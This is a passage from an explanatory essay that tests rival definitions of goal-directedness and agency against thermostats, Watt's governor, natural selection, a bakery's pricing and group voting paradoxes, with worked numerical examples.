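The 80 per cent mouse might not care much about cheese, or it might have a poor sense of smell. MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives it 0.19 nats in both cases. The problem gets worse as tasks get harder. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) compares an agent's steps through a grid with the optimal ones. The agent's choices became less optimal and more uncertain in larger and more cluttered grids, and its accuracy fell as its distance from the goal increased. A tester who used accuracy to measure goal-directedness would conclude that the agent cared less about distant goals, when it may only have found long routes harder to plan.

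*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore defines goal-directedness as how willing a model is to use its abilities. As Rajcic and Søgaard describe the method, the tester first estimates a model's abilities in controlled settings, then works out the best it could do with them and compares this with what it actually does. If the mouse can smell which way the cheese is only 80 per cent of the time, the best it can do is go to the cheese 80 per cent of the time, and if it does so it should count as fully goal-directed. Most of the models tested, from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, fell short of this standard.

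This separates the two explanations only if the estimates of ability are accurate. A model that makes little effort in the preliminary tests will seem less able than it is, so its later performance will look closer to its best. The method also can't show whether the wind-up mouse wants the cheese, because the toy can only go right, which makes its best and worst performance the same.

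## Thermostats and other simple feedback controllers

A thermostat responds to its surroundings, but always by the same rule. It falls between a wind-up mouse, which doesn't respond to cheese at all, and a live mouse, which can learn that someone has moved the cheese.

A thermostat with its dial set to 20 °C turns a heater on when the room falls below 19.5 °C, turns it off when the room rises above 20.5 °C, and leaves it unchanged in between. If the room gains 2 degrees an hour with the heater on and loses 1 degree an hour with it off on a winter day, the heater alternates between 30 minutes on and an hour off, and the room stays within the one-degree band.

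The main definitions disagree about the thermostat. If a heater that switched at random would leave the room equally likely to be anywhere from 12 to 28 °C, the band is 1/16 of the range and the thermostat scores 4 bits on Yudkowsky's measure. But it fails his second condition, because the switching rule predicts everything that "it wants 20 degrees" predicts. Under Flint's definition, the room, heater and thermostat together are an optimizing system, since the temperature returns to the band after someone opens a window. Hubinger and colleagues' definition excludes the thermostat because it doesn't compare options, even though it has a target on its dial. Orseau and colleagues' definition probably classifies it as a device rather than an agent, because its rule is so short. MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives it the maximum of 0.69 nats for each decision made outside the band, because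 it always picks the setting that brings the room back.

### Swapping the heater for a cooler

Suppose someone replaces the heater with a cooler. The room starts at 20 °C with the cooler off and drifts down to 19.5 °C in half an hour. The thermostat then turns the cooler on, and the room starts losing 3 degrees an hour. Because the room stays below 19.5 °C, the thermostat never turns the cooler off. Two hours later the room is at 13.5 °C, whereas with a dead battery in the thermostat it would have fallen only to 17.5 °C.

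Two of the definitions give nearly the same result after the swap. The room now settles at the lowest temperature the cooler can maintain, and returns to it after someone lights a fire for an hour, so Flint's definition would still count this as an optimizing system, but with a different target. MacDermott and colleagues' measure still gives 0.69 nats, because the thermostat now picks the worse setting as reliably as it used to pick the better one.

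Kenton and colleagues define an agent by whether it would adapt. A thermostat would not adapt if its heater were swapped for a cooler, so they argue that it is not an agent on its own. But its designers would probably have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does adapt, and counts as an agent. Kenton and colleagues admit that having to include the designers may seem inconvenient, but they think simple agents do get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them.

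A secret swap would also fool a person for a while, so the definition asks what a system would do if it knew about the change. A person could learn of the swap by reading a note on the cooler or feeling the cold air, but the thermostat has only one sensor and one rule, and no information about the swap could change that rule.

The case is harder if the thermostat also records whether the room warms faster with its output on or off, and uses the warmer setting whenever the room is too cold. After the swap, this device would record that the room loses 3 degrees an hour with the output on and 1 degree an hour with it off, and would leave the cooler off. By adapting, it passes the test that the ordinary thermostat fails, yet few people would say that some extra lines of code had turned a non-agent into an agent. In 1948 the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built a machine that went further.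 His homeostat changed its own internal connections at random whenever its needles strayed too far, until it reached a stable arrangement. It could recover even after someone reversed one of its connections.

It seems better, then, to ask how many kinds of change a system can cope with. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, treats agency as a matter of degree, starting with a thermostat, and uses a thermostat wired to an air conditioner to show where its pursuit of a temperature breaks down. He connects the example to a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt. Suppose an agent does nearly as well as possible under each of a wide range of changes to its surroundings, and someone tells it each time which change is in force. Under some technical conditions, an observer who knows the agent's goal can then infer an approximately correct causal model of those surroundings from its choices.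 The improved thermostat's choices would reveal only whether its output warms or cools the room, and the ordinary thermostat's wouldn't reveal even that.

### Purpose as feedback

The argument about such devices goes back to the Second World War. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow were trying to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. They then wrote a short essay with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth on what makes behaviour purposeful.

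Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, look only at an object's outward behaviour, which they define as any change in the object relative to its surroundings. Behaviour is *active* if the object supplies the energy for it. Active behaviour is *purposeful* if an observer can interpret it as directed towards a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation to something else. Purposeful behaviour is *teleological* if the object also uses negative feedback, meaning that its distance from the goal controls what it does next.

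"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) tests its definition of purposeful behavior on several machines. A roulette wheel has no purpose, since its makers designed it to have none. A clock has a purpose for its owner, but its movement doesn't lead to any final condition. A gun can hit a target, but someone can also fire it at random. A torpedo that steers towards its target does have a purpose of its own. The paper doesn't mention thermostats, but a thermostat connected to a heater fits the definition well, because the difference between the room's temperature and the set temperature, say 20 °C, determines whether the heater runs.

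With the cooler, cold leads to more cold, so the feedback is positive and, on this account, the purpose is gone, although nothing inside the thermostat has changed. The purpose must therefore belong to the whole loop of sensor, switch, heater and room. This is hard to accept for people, as one of the essay's own examples shows. Rosenblueth and colleagues compare a machine that overshoots its target by more each time with a patient whose cerebellum is damaged. When the patient tries to lift a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely and the water spills. He plainly still wants a drink, even though his feedback has failed.

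The definition also has some internal tension. Rosenblueth and colleagues write that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, but they recognize purposeful behaviour without it, such as a snake's strike at a frog, which is too fast for the snake to correct midway.

Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, replied by objecting to the wording. If behaviour is any change relative to the surroundings, then a still object "behaves" whenever other things move around it. This refutes the definition of behaviour but not the definition of purpose, because purposeful behaviour must be active and a still object supplies no energy.

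A more serious problem arises when Taylor tries to restate negative feedback more plainly, as behaviour whose effects act back on the object to oppose that behaviour. A fire in a sealed room meets that description. It supplies its own energy and burns more weakly as it uses up the oxygen, but nobody thinks its goal is to go out. The original wording may exclude the fire, because it requires an error measured from "a relatively specific goal". But then the tester has to know the goal before looking for feedback, and feedback was supposed to make the idea of a goal precise.

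Rosenblueth and Wiener's *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior* (1950) replied to Taylor's comments in the same issue of *Philosophy of Science* and defended studying animals and machines by the same methods. In 1959, the philosopher Israel Scheffler added the counterexample of a cat that crouches in front of an empty mousehole. The cat is after a mouse, but there is no mouse to send signals or to be any distance away. A thermostat does not have this problem. If its heater is too weak to warm the room to 20 °C, it still has an error to respond to, because a temperature can be a target without ever having occurred in the room. An account built on feedback may therefore suit thermostats and torpedoes better than it suits cats.

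### Beliefs in a thermostat

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, ascribed beliefs as well as a goal to a thermostat much like the one above. In his account, it can believe that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and its goal is for the room to be OK. It has no beliefs about the weather or about its own beliefs. McCarthy granted that nobody needs these ascriptions to understand thermostats, but he thought they were legitimate, and useful because such a simple case makes it clear what ascribing a belief involves.

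John Searle replied in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) that the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, so a theory that gives beliefs to thermostats has already failed. He and McCarthy agree that McCarthy's theory gives beliefs to thermostats, but disagree about whether that counts against it. McCarthy treats the thermostat more like the number zero, an odd-looking case worth including because it makes the general theory simpler.

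Dennett's *True Believers* points out that a thermostat's control mechanism, attached to different equipment, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. Nothing about the mechanism's internal states makes them about heat in particular. All an observer can say from the mechanism alone is that something is too much or too little, and that a certain output is supposed to correct it.

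Dennett then gives the thermostat an eye that can recognize shivering people, an ear so that someone can tell it how cold it is, and enough geography to conclude that Winnipeg in December is probably cold. He also gives it more ways to act, such as buying fuel from the cheapest dealer and checking the insulation. Each addition leaves fewer other jobs that its internal states could fit, until almost the only interpretation left is that it is keeping this building warm. Dennett sees no point at which real beliefs suddenly appear.

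The simple thermostat is connected to the heater only by a wire, so it cannot tell if the heater is replaced with a cooler. The enriched thermostat could see people putting on coats while the supposed heater was running. Such connections narrow down what the device's goal is and help it keep pursuing that goal when something changes.

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Fred Dretske asked why a device's internal states have the effects they do. Many thermostats contain a strip of two metals that bends as it cools and closes a switch. The cold explains why the strip bends now, but not why bending turns on a heater. Bending does that because an electrician, knowing that the bend indicates the temperature, connected the strip to the heater. What the strip indicates therefore helps explain its effect only through the electrician's knowledge.

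On Dretske's account, a mouse that learns to follow the smell of cheese differs from an ordinary thermostat. The smell came to control the mouse's movements because it indicated cheese, and this happened through the mouse's own history of rewards. The improved thermostat goes a little way toward meeting Dretske's requirement, because its own experience determines which setting it uses when the room is cold, but an engineer still chose what it would learn and for what purpose. Dretske and Kenton et al. both trace the ordinary thermostat's apparent goal to the people who built it. Dretske asks what explains the wiring, while Kenton et al. ask what would have changed it.

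### The Watt governor

A thermostat at least has a number on its dial. The governor that James Watt fitted to steam engines has none. Two weighted arms hang from a spindle that the engine turns. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and partly close the steam valve, which slows the engine down again. At a steady speed, the angle of the arms from the vertical satisfies

cos(angle) = g / (arm length × speed²)

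where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s², and the speed is in radians per second. Arms 30 centimetres long settle at about 34 degrees when the spindle makes 60 turns a minute, and at about 62 degrees when it makes 80.

Most definitions treat the governor like the thermostat. The engine returns to its usual speed after a change in load, so Flint's definition includes the whole system, although no part of it searches. If someone reverses the linkage so that rising arms open the valve, the engine races, and the governor does not correct the mistake. The difference is that the thermostat's target is explicitly represented as "20", whereas the governor's target speed depends jointly on its arms, linkage and valve.

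Tim van Gelder made the governor famous among philosophers in *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995). He contrasted it with an imaginary computer that measures the engine's speed, compares it with the desired speed, calculates a correction and adjusts the valve. Watt's governor does the same job without any of those steps. Van Gelder thought it was wrong to say that the angle of the arms represents the speed, because the arms and the engine influence each other at every moment, and the formula above holds only once they have settled.

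Manuel Baltieri, Christopher Buckley and Jelle Bruineberg (2020) nevertheless described the governor in the terms van Gelder rejected. In *Predictions in the Eye of the Beholder*, they used active inference, a theory in which brains reduce the error in their predictions, to derive equations in which the governor "predicts" the engine and acts to reduce its prediction error. They treated the model of the engine as part of an observer's description and did not conclude that governors think. They argued that if virtually any system can be described this way, the description explains little about minds. A definition of "agent" that required only such a mathematical description could include almost any system, just as Dennett's lectern can be described as wanting to stay put.

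### Recent verdicts

Several recent papers use the thermostat to show where agency begins, and they put the line in different places.

| Source | What the source looks for | Verdict on a thermostat |
|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues | adapting when actions have different effects | not an agent alone, but an agent with its design process |
| *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* | acting towards an objective, a model of outcomes, adaptation | reacts, but has no model and doesn't adapt, so excluded |
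| Adlam and colleagues | modelling the world, comparing actions, reliably taking the best | not an agent in this sense |
| Kagan and colleagues | processing rules that change with the system's own activity | lacks a necessary condition |
| Levine | no single requirement, since agency comes in degrees | low on the scale |
| Ferreira | five elements, all of which must be present | 22 per cent on general elements, not an agent |

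In *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025) ask whether a purely quantum system could deliberate as people do, so they use a sense of "agent" that excludes thermostats. They don't claim it is the only correct sense, and they note that Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook classes such devices as "simple reflex agents", the most basic of five kinds of agent.

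Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, excludes the thermostat because it only compares the latest reading with a threshold and doesn't weigh how much a situation matters. Ferreira gives the thermostat a score of 22 per cent, averaged over nine elements, and gives a scheduled automation rule the same score. The thermostat senses the results of its own switching and the scheduled rule doesn't, so the score doesn't reflect the distinction on which Rosenblueth and colleagues based their account.

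The most puzzling treatment is in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, by Brett Kagan and colleagues. They write that "most people would not want to conclude that a thermostat is a true agent", but cite no survey. They then sort systems into three classes:

- Class I systems multiply the input by a factor that doesn't depend on it, apart from noise. They have no memory, and anyone who knows the factor can work out the input from the output.
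- Class II systems transform the input by a fixed rule that can lose information, and may keep a memory of past inputs.
- Class III systems change the rule itself in response to their own past activity. Only these can be agents, though being in the class is not enough.

Kagan and colleagues put "classical on/off thermostats" in Class I and "Bang Bang thermostats" in Class II, but these are usually the same device. Engineers call a controller "bang-bang" when it switches abruptly between two settings, as most household thermostats do.

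The thermostat described above belongs in Class II according to the formulas. An observer who knows only that the heater is on can't tell whether the room is at 12 or 19 °C, so the input can't be recovered from the output. At 20 °C the heater may be on or off depending on which threshold the room crossed last, so the device also has one bit of memory. A thermostat with a single threshold would have no memory, but it would still lose the exact temperature, and Kagan and colleagues list thresholding among the things a Class II rule can do.

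Their simulation doesn't support the Class I label either. Its "thermostatic switch" turns on and off at regular intervals regardless of its input, so it is a timer. They find no hysteresis, meaning that the output doesn't depend on the input's history, and take this as evidence that the switch has no memory. A thermostat with two thresholds would have shown hysteresis.

The mistake doesn't affect their verdict on ordinary thermostats, since neither class is enough for agency. But the improved thermostat changes its rule in response to the effects of its own output, so it seems to belong in Class III with brains and learning networks. If most people would refuse to call that an agent too, then excluding it depends almost entirely on conditions that Kagan and colleagues have not yet supplied.

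These disagreements are about whether a goal can belong to a whole feedback loop or has to belong to the device, whether a goal that came from a designer counts as the device's own, and how much change a system must be able to handle, not about what a thermostat does. Searle and McCarthy would have predicted the same temperature in the room with the cooler. The answers to these questions depend partly on what someone wants to know. An engineer who wants to stop a heating system from overshooting can treat the whole loop as having a goal and ignore who designed it. A tenant who wants to know why the flat is at 13.5 °C has to look beyond the thermostat, to whoever replaced the heater.

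## Natural selection as a test case

The human body regulates its temperature much as a thermostat regulates a room's, but nobody designed it. This ability evolved through natural selection, in which inherited traits become more common when the organisms that carry them leave more offspring. Anyone who says a thermostat's goal comes from its designers has to decide whether the body's goal can come from natural selection in the same way.

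People often treat three questions about natural selection as one: whether it is an optimizer, whether it has a goal, such as high *fitness* (in its simplest form, the number of surviving offspring an organism leaves), and whether the organisms it produces have that goal too. The answers can differ. A process might improve something without aiming at it, and what it produces need not share its goal, just as toys don't share their maker's goal of earning money.

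### The case for calling selection an optimizer

In the sooty cities of industrial England, birds found dark peppered moths harder to see than light ones. *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (Sotala, 2023) uses a hypothetical example in which a light moth leaves 3 surviving offspring and a dark moth leaves 4. If the two types start equally common and breed true, 88 per cent of the moths are dark after seven generations. Starting from 1 per cent, dark moths would reach 99 per cent in about 32 generations.

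Advantages like this accumulate. Suppose an eye works best with the right variant of each of 20 genes, and each gene has two variants. An organism that drew its genes at random would have a 1 in 1,048,576 chance of getting the best combination, which therefore scores 20 bits on Yudkowsky's measure. But if each right variant improves sight a little by itself, selection can spread them one at a time. At the moths' rate, with each variant starting at 1 per cent, spreading all 20 this way would take about 640 generations.

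In 1930 the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher stated this tendency as his *fundamental theorem of natural selection*. In outline, selection raises average fitness faster when organisms differ more in their inherited fitness. For moths that breed true, the formula is

increase in average fitness per generation = variance in fitness / average fitness

With equal numbers of light and dark moths, average fitness is 3.5 and the variance is 0.25, so the average should rise by 0.07. It does, because four sevenths of the next generation are dark, which brings the average to 3.57. Since a variance can't be negative, the theorem seems to imply that selection never lowers average fitness.

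The biologist Alan Grafen tried to connect selection to the mathematics of rational choice. He compared a model of changing gene frequencies with a model of an individual that picks the available action that maximizes some quantity, and proved links between the two. For example, if every organism already does as well as it can, selection has no differences to act on. Conversely, if selection produces no change and no possible mutant could spread, every organism must be acting optimally.

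These links describe what a population at an optimum would look like, but don't show that selection will take it there. The philosopher Samir Okasha draws this conclusion in *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018). According to Robert Wilson's review of the book, Okasha finds no theoretical justification for the general claim that selection maximizes fitness, so biologists have to show case by case that traits are well adapted.

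Gardner (2019), in *The agent concept is a scientific tool*, replies that this misses the point of Fisher's theorem. He takes the theorem to identify the individual organism as the agent and high fitness as its goal, not to predict perfect adaptation. Biologists can then use that assumption to predict how organisms will differ. Okasha answers that Gardner is reading his own agenda into Fisher. Even if Gardner is right, his argument makes the organism the agent and leaves open whether selection is one too.

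### How selection can lower fitness

Selection acts only on variants that already exist. Suppose that organisms with neither of two mutations leave 3 offspring, organisms with just one leave 2, and organisms with both leave 5. A planner would accept the first mutation in order to get the second. Selection tends to eliminate each mutation when it appears alone, so the population may stay at 3 for a very long time. Gradient descent can get stuck in the same way, and most people still call it an optimizer, so this example doesn't settle whether selection is one. The label is harder to defend for a process that makes things steadily worse.

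The *prisoner's dilemma*, a standard game for two players, provides an example. Two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 1 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose that organisms meet at random, that each leaves as many offspring as its payoff, and that offspring behave like their parent. If a share p of the population cooperates, then

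- a cooperator gets 3p on average
- a defector gets 5p + (1 − p), or 1 + 4p

Defectors therefore do better whatever the value of p. The table starts with 99 per cent cooperators.

| Generation | Cooperators | Cooperator's payoff | Defector's payoff | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 2.97 | 4.96 | 2.99 |
| 5 | 88% | 2.64 | 4.53 | 2.87 |
| 8 | 58% | 1.74 | 3.32 | 2.40 |
| 10 | 25% | 0.76 | 2.02 | 1.70 |
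| 12 | 3% | 0.09 | 1.12 | 1.09 |

Selection alone lowers the average in every generation, from about 3 at the start to 1 by the end. The population nearly tripled each generation at first, but it ends up barely replacing itself.

Fisher's theorem holds in this example only in a narrower sense, which George Price worked out in 1972. It covers the effect of changing gene frequencies while everything else, including each type's payoff, stays the same. In the first generation, defectors increase from 1 to 1.7 per cent of the population. If cooperators still got 2.97 and defectors 4.96, this would raise the average payoff from 2.990 to 3.003, as the theorem predicts. But everyone now meets more defectors, so both types get less and the average falls to 2.983.

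The result also depends on who meets whom. In groups of clones, each individual would meet only its own type, so cooperators would get 3 and defectors would get 1. Selection would then favour cooperation and raise average fitness. This fits Gardner's view that biologists can treat a group as a fitness-maximizing agent when selection within it is absent or negligible.

Real populations can decline in the same way as the cooperators. Sotala takes an example from a textbook, in which some fruit bushes evolve trunks and shade their neighbours. A trunk is an advantage while trunks are rare. Once every plant has one, the plants shade each other, use energy to grow wood instead of fruit, and leave fewer offspring than the bushes did.

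Selection can't raise a population's average *relative* fitness, meaning fitness compared with the rest of the population, because that average is always 1. A defender could still say that selection maximizes relative fitness in the sense that it favors whichever variants have more of it. Defectors always have the higher relative fitness, so selection never fails by this standard. But the claim then means only that variants which reproduce more than their rivals become more common, which is true by definition.

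### Treating organisms or selection as agents

Biologists often write about evolution in the language of agents. Okasha's book distinguishes treating an evolved organism as an agent, as in "the cactus grows spines to protect itself", from treating selection itself as one, as in "Mother Nature chose the spines". Okasha thinks the first is often justified and the second tends to mislead.

For the first, he requires what he calls *unity of purpose*, meaning that an organism's traits must have evolved because they contribute to a single overall goal, its fitness. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha 2022) gives examples where this partly fails. Some male fruit flies carry an X chromosome with genes that destroy sperm bearing a Y chromosome. The flies produce far fewer sperm, which is bad for them but good for that X chromosome. An ant infected with a liver fluke climbs a blade of grass every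 evening and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep is more likely to eat it. The fluke needs to get inside a sheep, while the ant would do better on the ground. A biologist who treated either insect as a fully unified agent would misunderstand it.

Wilson objects that hardly any organism would meet this condition on a strict reading, because conflict among genes is common. If unity comes in degrees, as it does in people, the condition gives less guidance about when to stop treating something as an agent. This is a fair complaint about borderline cases, but the infected ant is not a borderline case.

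The condition also gives a reason not to treat selection as an agent. Selection produced both the ant's foraging, which keeps the ant alive, and the fluke's ability to make the ant climb, which gets it eaten. A single agent responsible for both would be working against itself.

Dennett is more willing to apply the intentional stance to selection, and holds that people can fully understand evolution only by doing so. Von Bülow (2014), in *Natural Selection and Dennett's Stances*, objects that Mother Nature's supposed beliefs add nothing to the explanation. To predict a chess player, an observer needs to know what she believes as well as what she wants, because she may lose after overlooking a threat. Nothing in selection corresponds to overlooking a threat. Dark moths spread in a sooty city because more of them survive, and attributing a belief about soot to Mother Nature does not help explain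 this. Veit (2021), in *Samir Okasha's Philosophy*, also thinks that treating selection as an agent probably does more harm than good, though he notes that the philosopher Hannah Rubin defends it.

### Whether fitness is the target

Sotala argues that fitness is a measure of how strongly selection favours a trait, not the target of selection. He imagines breeding 100 moths to be lighter. Thirty-six carry two copies of a "light" gene variant, 48 carry one light and one dark, and 16 carry two dark. He breeds all of the first group, three quarters of the second and half of the third, and each moth he breeds contributes 100 copies of the gene to the next generation. The light variant goes from 120 copies to 5,400, a fitness of 45, and the dark variant goes from 80 to 2,600, a fitness of 32.5.

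This breeder was optimizing for light moths, not for fitness, and the two numbers measure how strongly he favoured them. Sotala points out that the arithmetic is the same if birds do the choosing. *Concepts of fitness and selection* similarly argues that fitness measures the intensity of selection under each of four standard definitions, which explains why one can state the basic theory of evolution without mentioning fitness.

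A commenter on Sotala's essay replied that cause and effect run differently in breeding and in the wild. The breeder prefers light moths and so arranges for them to survive. In the wild, the surroundings determine which moths survive, and that determines which colour is favoured. If soot darkened the trees, the breeder would go on breeding light moths, but the wild population would turn dark. "Survive and reproduce" therefore predicts how the wild population changes better than any target colour does.

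Sotala answers that selection can reverse completely. Some bacteria produce a toxin along with an antidote to it. They spread by killing their rivals, but once every survivor is immune, the toxin wastes energy and selection favours bacteria that don't make it. Once the toxin is gone, the antidote wastes energy too. When no bacteria have the antidote, making the toxin gives an advantage again. Sotala compares this to training a Go program to win, then to lose, then to win again.

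Another commenter on Sotala's essay showed how to describe such reversals as one constant target. A species that moves from a cold place to a warm one first evolves long fur and then short fur, but selection favoured "long fur if cold, otherwise short fur" all along. A version of this rule that covered every possible environment would be equivalent to fitness.

A rule with a clause for every environment works as a goal, but only because the observer has fitted it to whatever selection does. The shorter version, "whatever leaves more offspring than its rivals", just describes selection. Both versions predict which moths will spread, but neither gives selection a goal it could fail to pursue, the way a route planner could fail to find the shortest route.

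### Whether organisms share the goal

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers*, argues that organisms don't have fitness as their goal, even if natural selection does. He takes the phrase "adaptation-executers" from the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides. People like sugar because their ancestors were often short of calories, and those who sought out sweet food left more descendants. People's taste buds still work the same way, although sugar is now cheap and too much of it is harmful. He adds that nobody whose deliberate goal was to spread their genes would eat a cookie unless they were starving.

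Kenton and colleagues test what a mouse is after by breaking the link between its position and the cheese. The same kind of test can be applied to people. They still have sex when contraception keeps it from leading to children, and adoptive parents care for their children even though raising them doesn't pass on the parents' genes. People evidently want sex and children for their own sake, not only as ways to spread genes.

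Biologists who treat fitness as an organism's goal usually don't contradict this, because they are explaining why a behavior evolved. Okasha gives the example of the worker honeybee, which eats eggs laid by other workers. A biologist may say that she wants the queen's offspring to be reared instead. This explains why the habit evolved, even though the bee's nervous system is too simple to contain such a wish.

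Sotala accepts that people don't pursue fitness as such, but he disputes the popular story that evolution made people want sex, which led to children until contraception recently broke the link. He argues that wanting sex was never enough, because children survive only if someone wants to look after them, and that people limited their families long before modern contraception. Among the Ayoreo foragers of Bolivia, anthropologists counted 54 infanticides in 141 births. On his account, selection made people want several things, including sex, children and other things unrelated to either, and people still want roughly the same things but weigh them differently in different conditions.

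The first commenter agreed with most of this but thought the main point still held. The desires are old, but in modern conditions they lead to far fewer children. This is why some AI researchers use evolution as a warning that a system trained for one result may later produce another. Sotala accepted that warning but rejected the stronger claim that evolution shows such a system will probably come to pursue something unrecognizable, partly because engineers can keep a training target constant and evolution didn't.

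*Are humans misaligned with evolution* includes one contributor's opposing view that humanity is an excellent example of success because its genes have spread so widely. But that result can't establish what people are trying to do, since wheat has also spread widely without trying to do anything.

### Verdicts that depend on timescale

The main definitions give the following verdicts on selection itself.

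| Definition | Verdict on selection | What the verdict depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's bits | 20 bits for the eye, 0 bits for the defectors | how the observer ranks outcomes (here by eyesight and by average payoff) |
| Flint's convergence | an optimizing system, if the surroundings hold steady | timescale and target |
| Hubinger and colleagues' internal search | excluded on a strict reading | what counts as representing an objective |
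| Kenton and colleagues' adaptation | passes over many generations, fails over one | timescale |
| Orseau and colleagues' agents and devices | probably a device | how short the rule "better reproducers spread" is |
| MacDermott and colleagues' measure | the maximum for "raise the average payoff" in the game | whether reliable failure counts as success |

The last verdict comes from treating each generation as a choice between more cooperators and more defectors. Selection produces the worse option, more defectors, every time, so it scores as highly as the mouse that always avoids the cheese.

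The internal-search definition has a different problem, which is that it excludes selection when read strictly. Selection does try out many variants and keep the more successful ones, though on living organisms and in a single history, but nothing in a wood full of moths and birds stores a measure of fitness for comparing the variants. Yet Hubinger and colleagues call people mesa-optimizers, so they need selection to count as the optimizer that produced people. A looser reading, on which differences in survival themselves represent the objective, would include selection, but it would also include a sieve, which represents an objective about grain size just as well.

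Peppered moths meet Flint's definition if the trees stay sooty. As long as some moths are dark at the start, nearly all will be dark within a few decades, since the moths have about one generation a year. If someone released a thousand light moths, the population would turn dark again. But if the trees alternated between two sooty years and two clean ones, the advantage would reverse each time. A population that started half dark would rise to 64 per cent dark, fall back to half, and repeat this cycle forever. It would never settle on a colour, even though selection would be just as strong throughout.

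Kenton and colleagues' test gives a similar result. If a tester changes how colour affects survival, the population barely responds within one summer but changes colour over fifty years. If the tester also removes the birds, so that colour no longer matters, the population's colour stops shifting steadily in one direction.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the same test shows that selection depends on what each individual gains over its rivals, not on the population's average payoff. If the payoff for mutual cooperation rises from 3 to 4, defectors still take over, even though the population now has more to lose. If the payoff for exploiting a cooperator falls from 5 to 2 instead, a population with 99 per cent cooperators stays cooperative.

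A tester has to wait longer when the advantage is smaller or the generations are longer. A variant that gives its carriers 1 per cent more offspring takes about 920 generations to go from 1 to 99 per cent of a population. For bacteria that divide every 20 minutes, this is less than two weeks. For people, at 25 years a generation, it is about 23,000 years, so a gene for disliking sugar would have barely spread since sugar became cheap. A tester who watched for ten years would conclude that selection adapts in bacteria but not in people, though the process is the same in both.

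## Markets, firms and insect colonies as test cases

The people who run a firm usually try to make it succeed, whereas moths in a sooty wood don't try to darken their population. A tester therefore has to decide whether the firm has a goal of its own or whether its people's goals account for everything it does. The same problem comes up with markets and insect colonies. In each case the answer depends on where the collective's boundary lies, whether its goal stays the same over time, and whether attributing a goal to the whole lets an observer predict anything that observing the members doesn't.

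### A firm that sets a price

Suppose the price-setting firm in Kenton and colleagues' example is a bakery. If it charges p pounds a cake, it sells 100 − 5p cakes a day, and each cake costs £4 to make. Its daily profit, (p − 4)(100 − 5p), peaks at £320, when it charges £12 and sells 40 cakes. If customers become more sensitive to price, so that it sells only 100 − 10p cakes a day, the best price falls to £7, and the bakery would sell nothing if it kept charging £12.

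An observer who assumes that a bakery wants profit can predict a price cut without knowing who sets the prices. The prediction still holds if the manager leaves and someone equally competent takes over. Talking about the firm is useful here because many different sets of employees would make the same cut.

But the price cut doesn't show that profit is the goal. In 1959 the economist William Baumol suggested that managers of large firms often pursue sales revenue, as long as profits are acceptable. A bakery that maximized revenue would also cut its price, from £10 to £5. Raising the cost of making a cake from £4 to £6 would distinguish the two goals. Under the original conditions, the profit-seeking bakery would raise its price from £12 to £13, while the revenue-seeking one would stay at £10. A new owner could switch the bakery from one goal to the other without changing the staff or the ovens.

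Where the tester draws the firm's boundary also matters, because Kenton and colleagues ask what the firm would do if it were aware of the change. A cashier may have noticed customers walking out when the manager has not. If the tester counts the cashier's knowledge as the firm's, the firm knew and failed to adapt, but if only the manager's knowledge counts, the firm has not yet been tested fairly.

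### Three directors and a contradiction

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit give the best-known conditions for group agency in *Group Agency* (2011). An agent needs states that represent how things are, states that specify how things should be, and the capacity to act when the two don't match. A group that meets these conditions must also keep its attitudes reasonably consistent, or it won't be able to act on them. In *Group agency and social ontology*, List summarizes their view that good social science often has to ascribe intentional states to groups, though group agency has "individualistic" foundations.

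Their main argument is about votes. Suppose the bakery's three directors will open a second shop only if the town has enough customers (P) and the bank will lend the money (Q).

| | P | Q | P and Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Director 2 | yes | no | no |
| Director 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each director is consistent, but the majority accepts P, accepts Q and rejects "P and Q". This is the *discursive dilemma*. *Individual Rationality Needn't Generalize to Rational Consensus* works through a legal version, in which three judges decide whether a defendant had a contractual duty not to do something and whether he did it.

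The board can avoid contradicting itself by voting only on P and on Q, and drawing the conclusion from the results. It then opens the shop, although two of the three directors think it shouldn't. Suppose that director 3 instead believes there are enough customers but the bank won't lend. The directors' opinions on "P and Q" are the same as before, one yes and two noes, but this time Q loses and the board doesn't open the shop. So nobody can work out the board's view of "P and Q" from the directors' views of "P and Q" alone.

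List and Pettit proved in 2002 that the problem extends beyond majority voting. No procedure can at once accept every consistent combination of individual views, always give consistent and complete answers, treat all members equally, and settle each proposition by the same rule from the members' views on that proposition alone. They conclude that a group's attitudes are not a simple function of its members' attitudes. An observer may need to know the board's existing commitments to predict its next decision.

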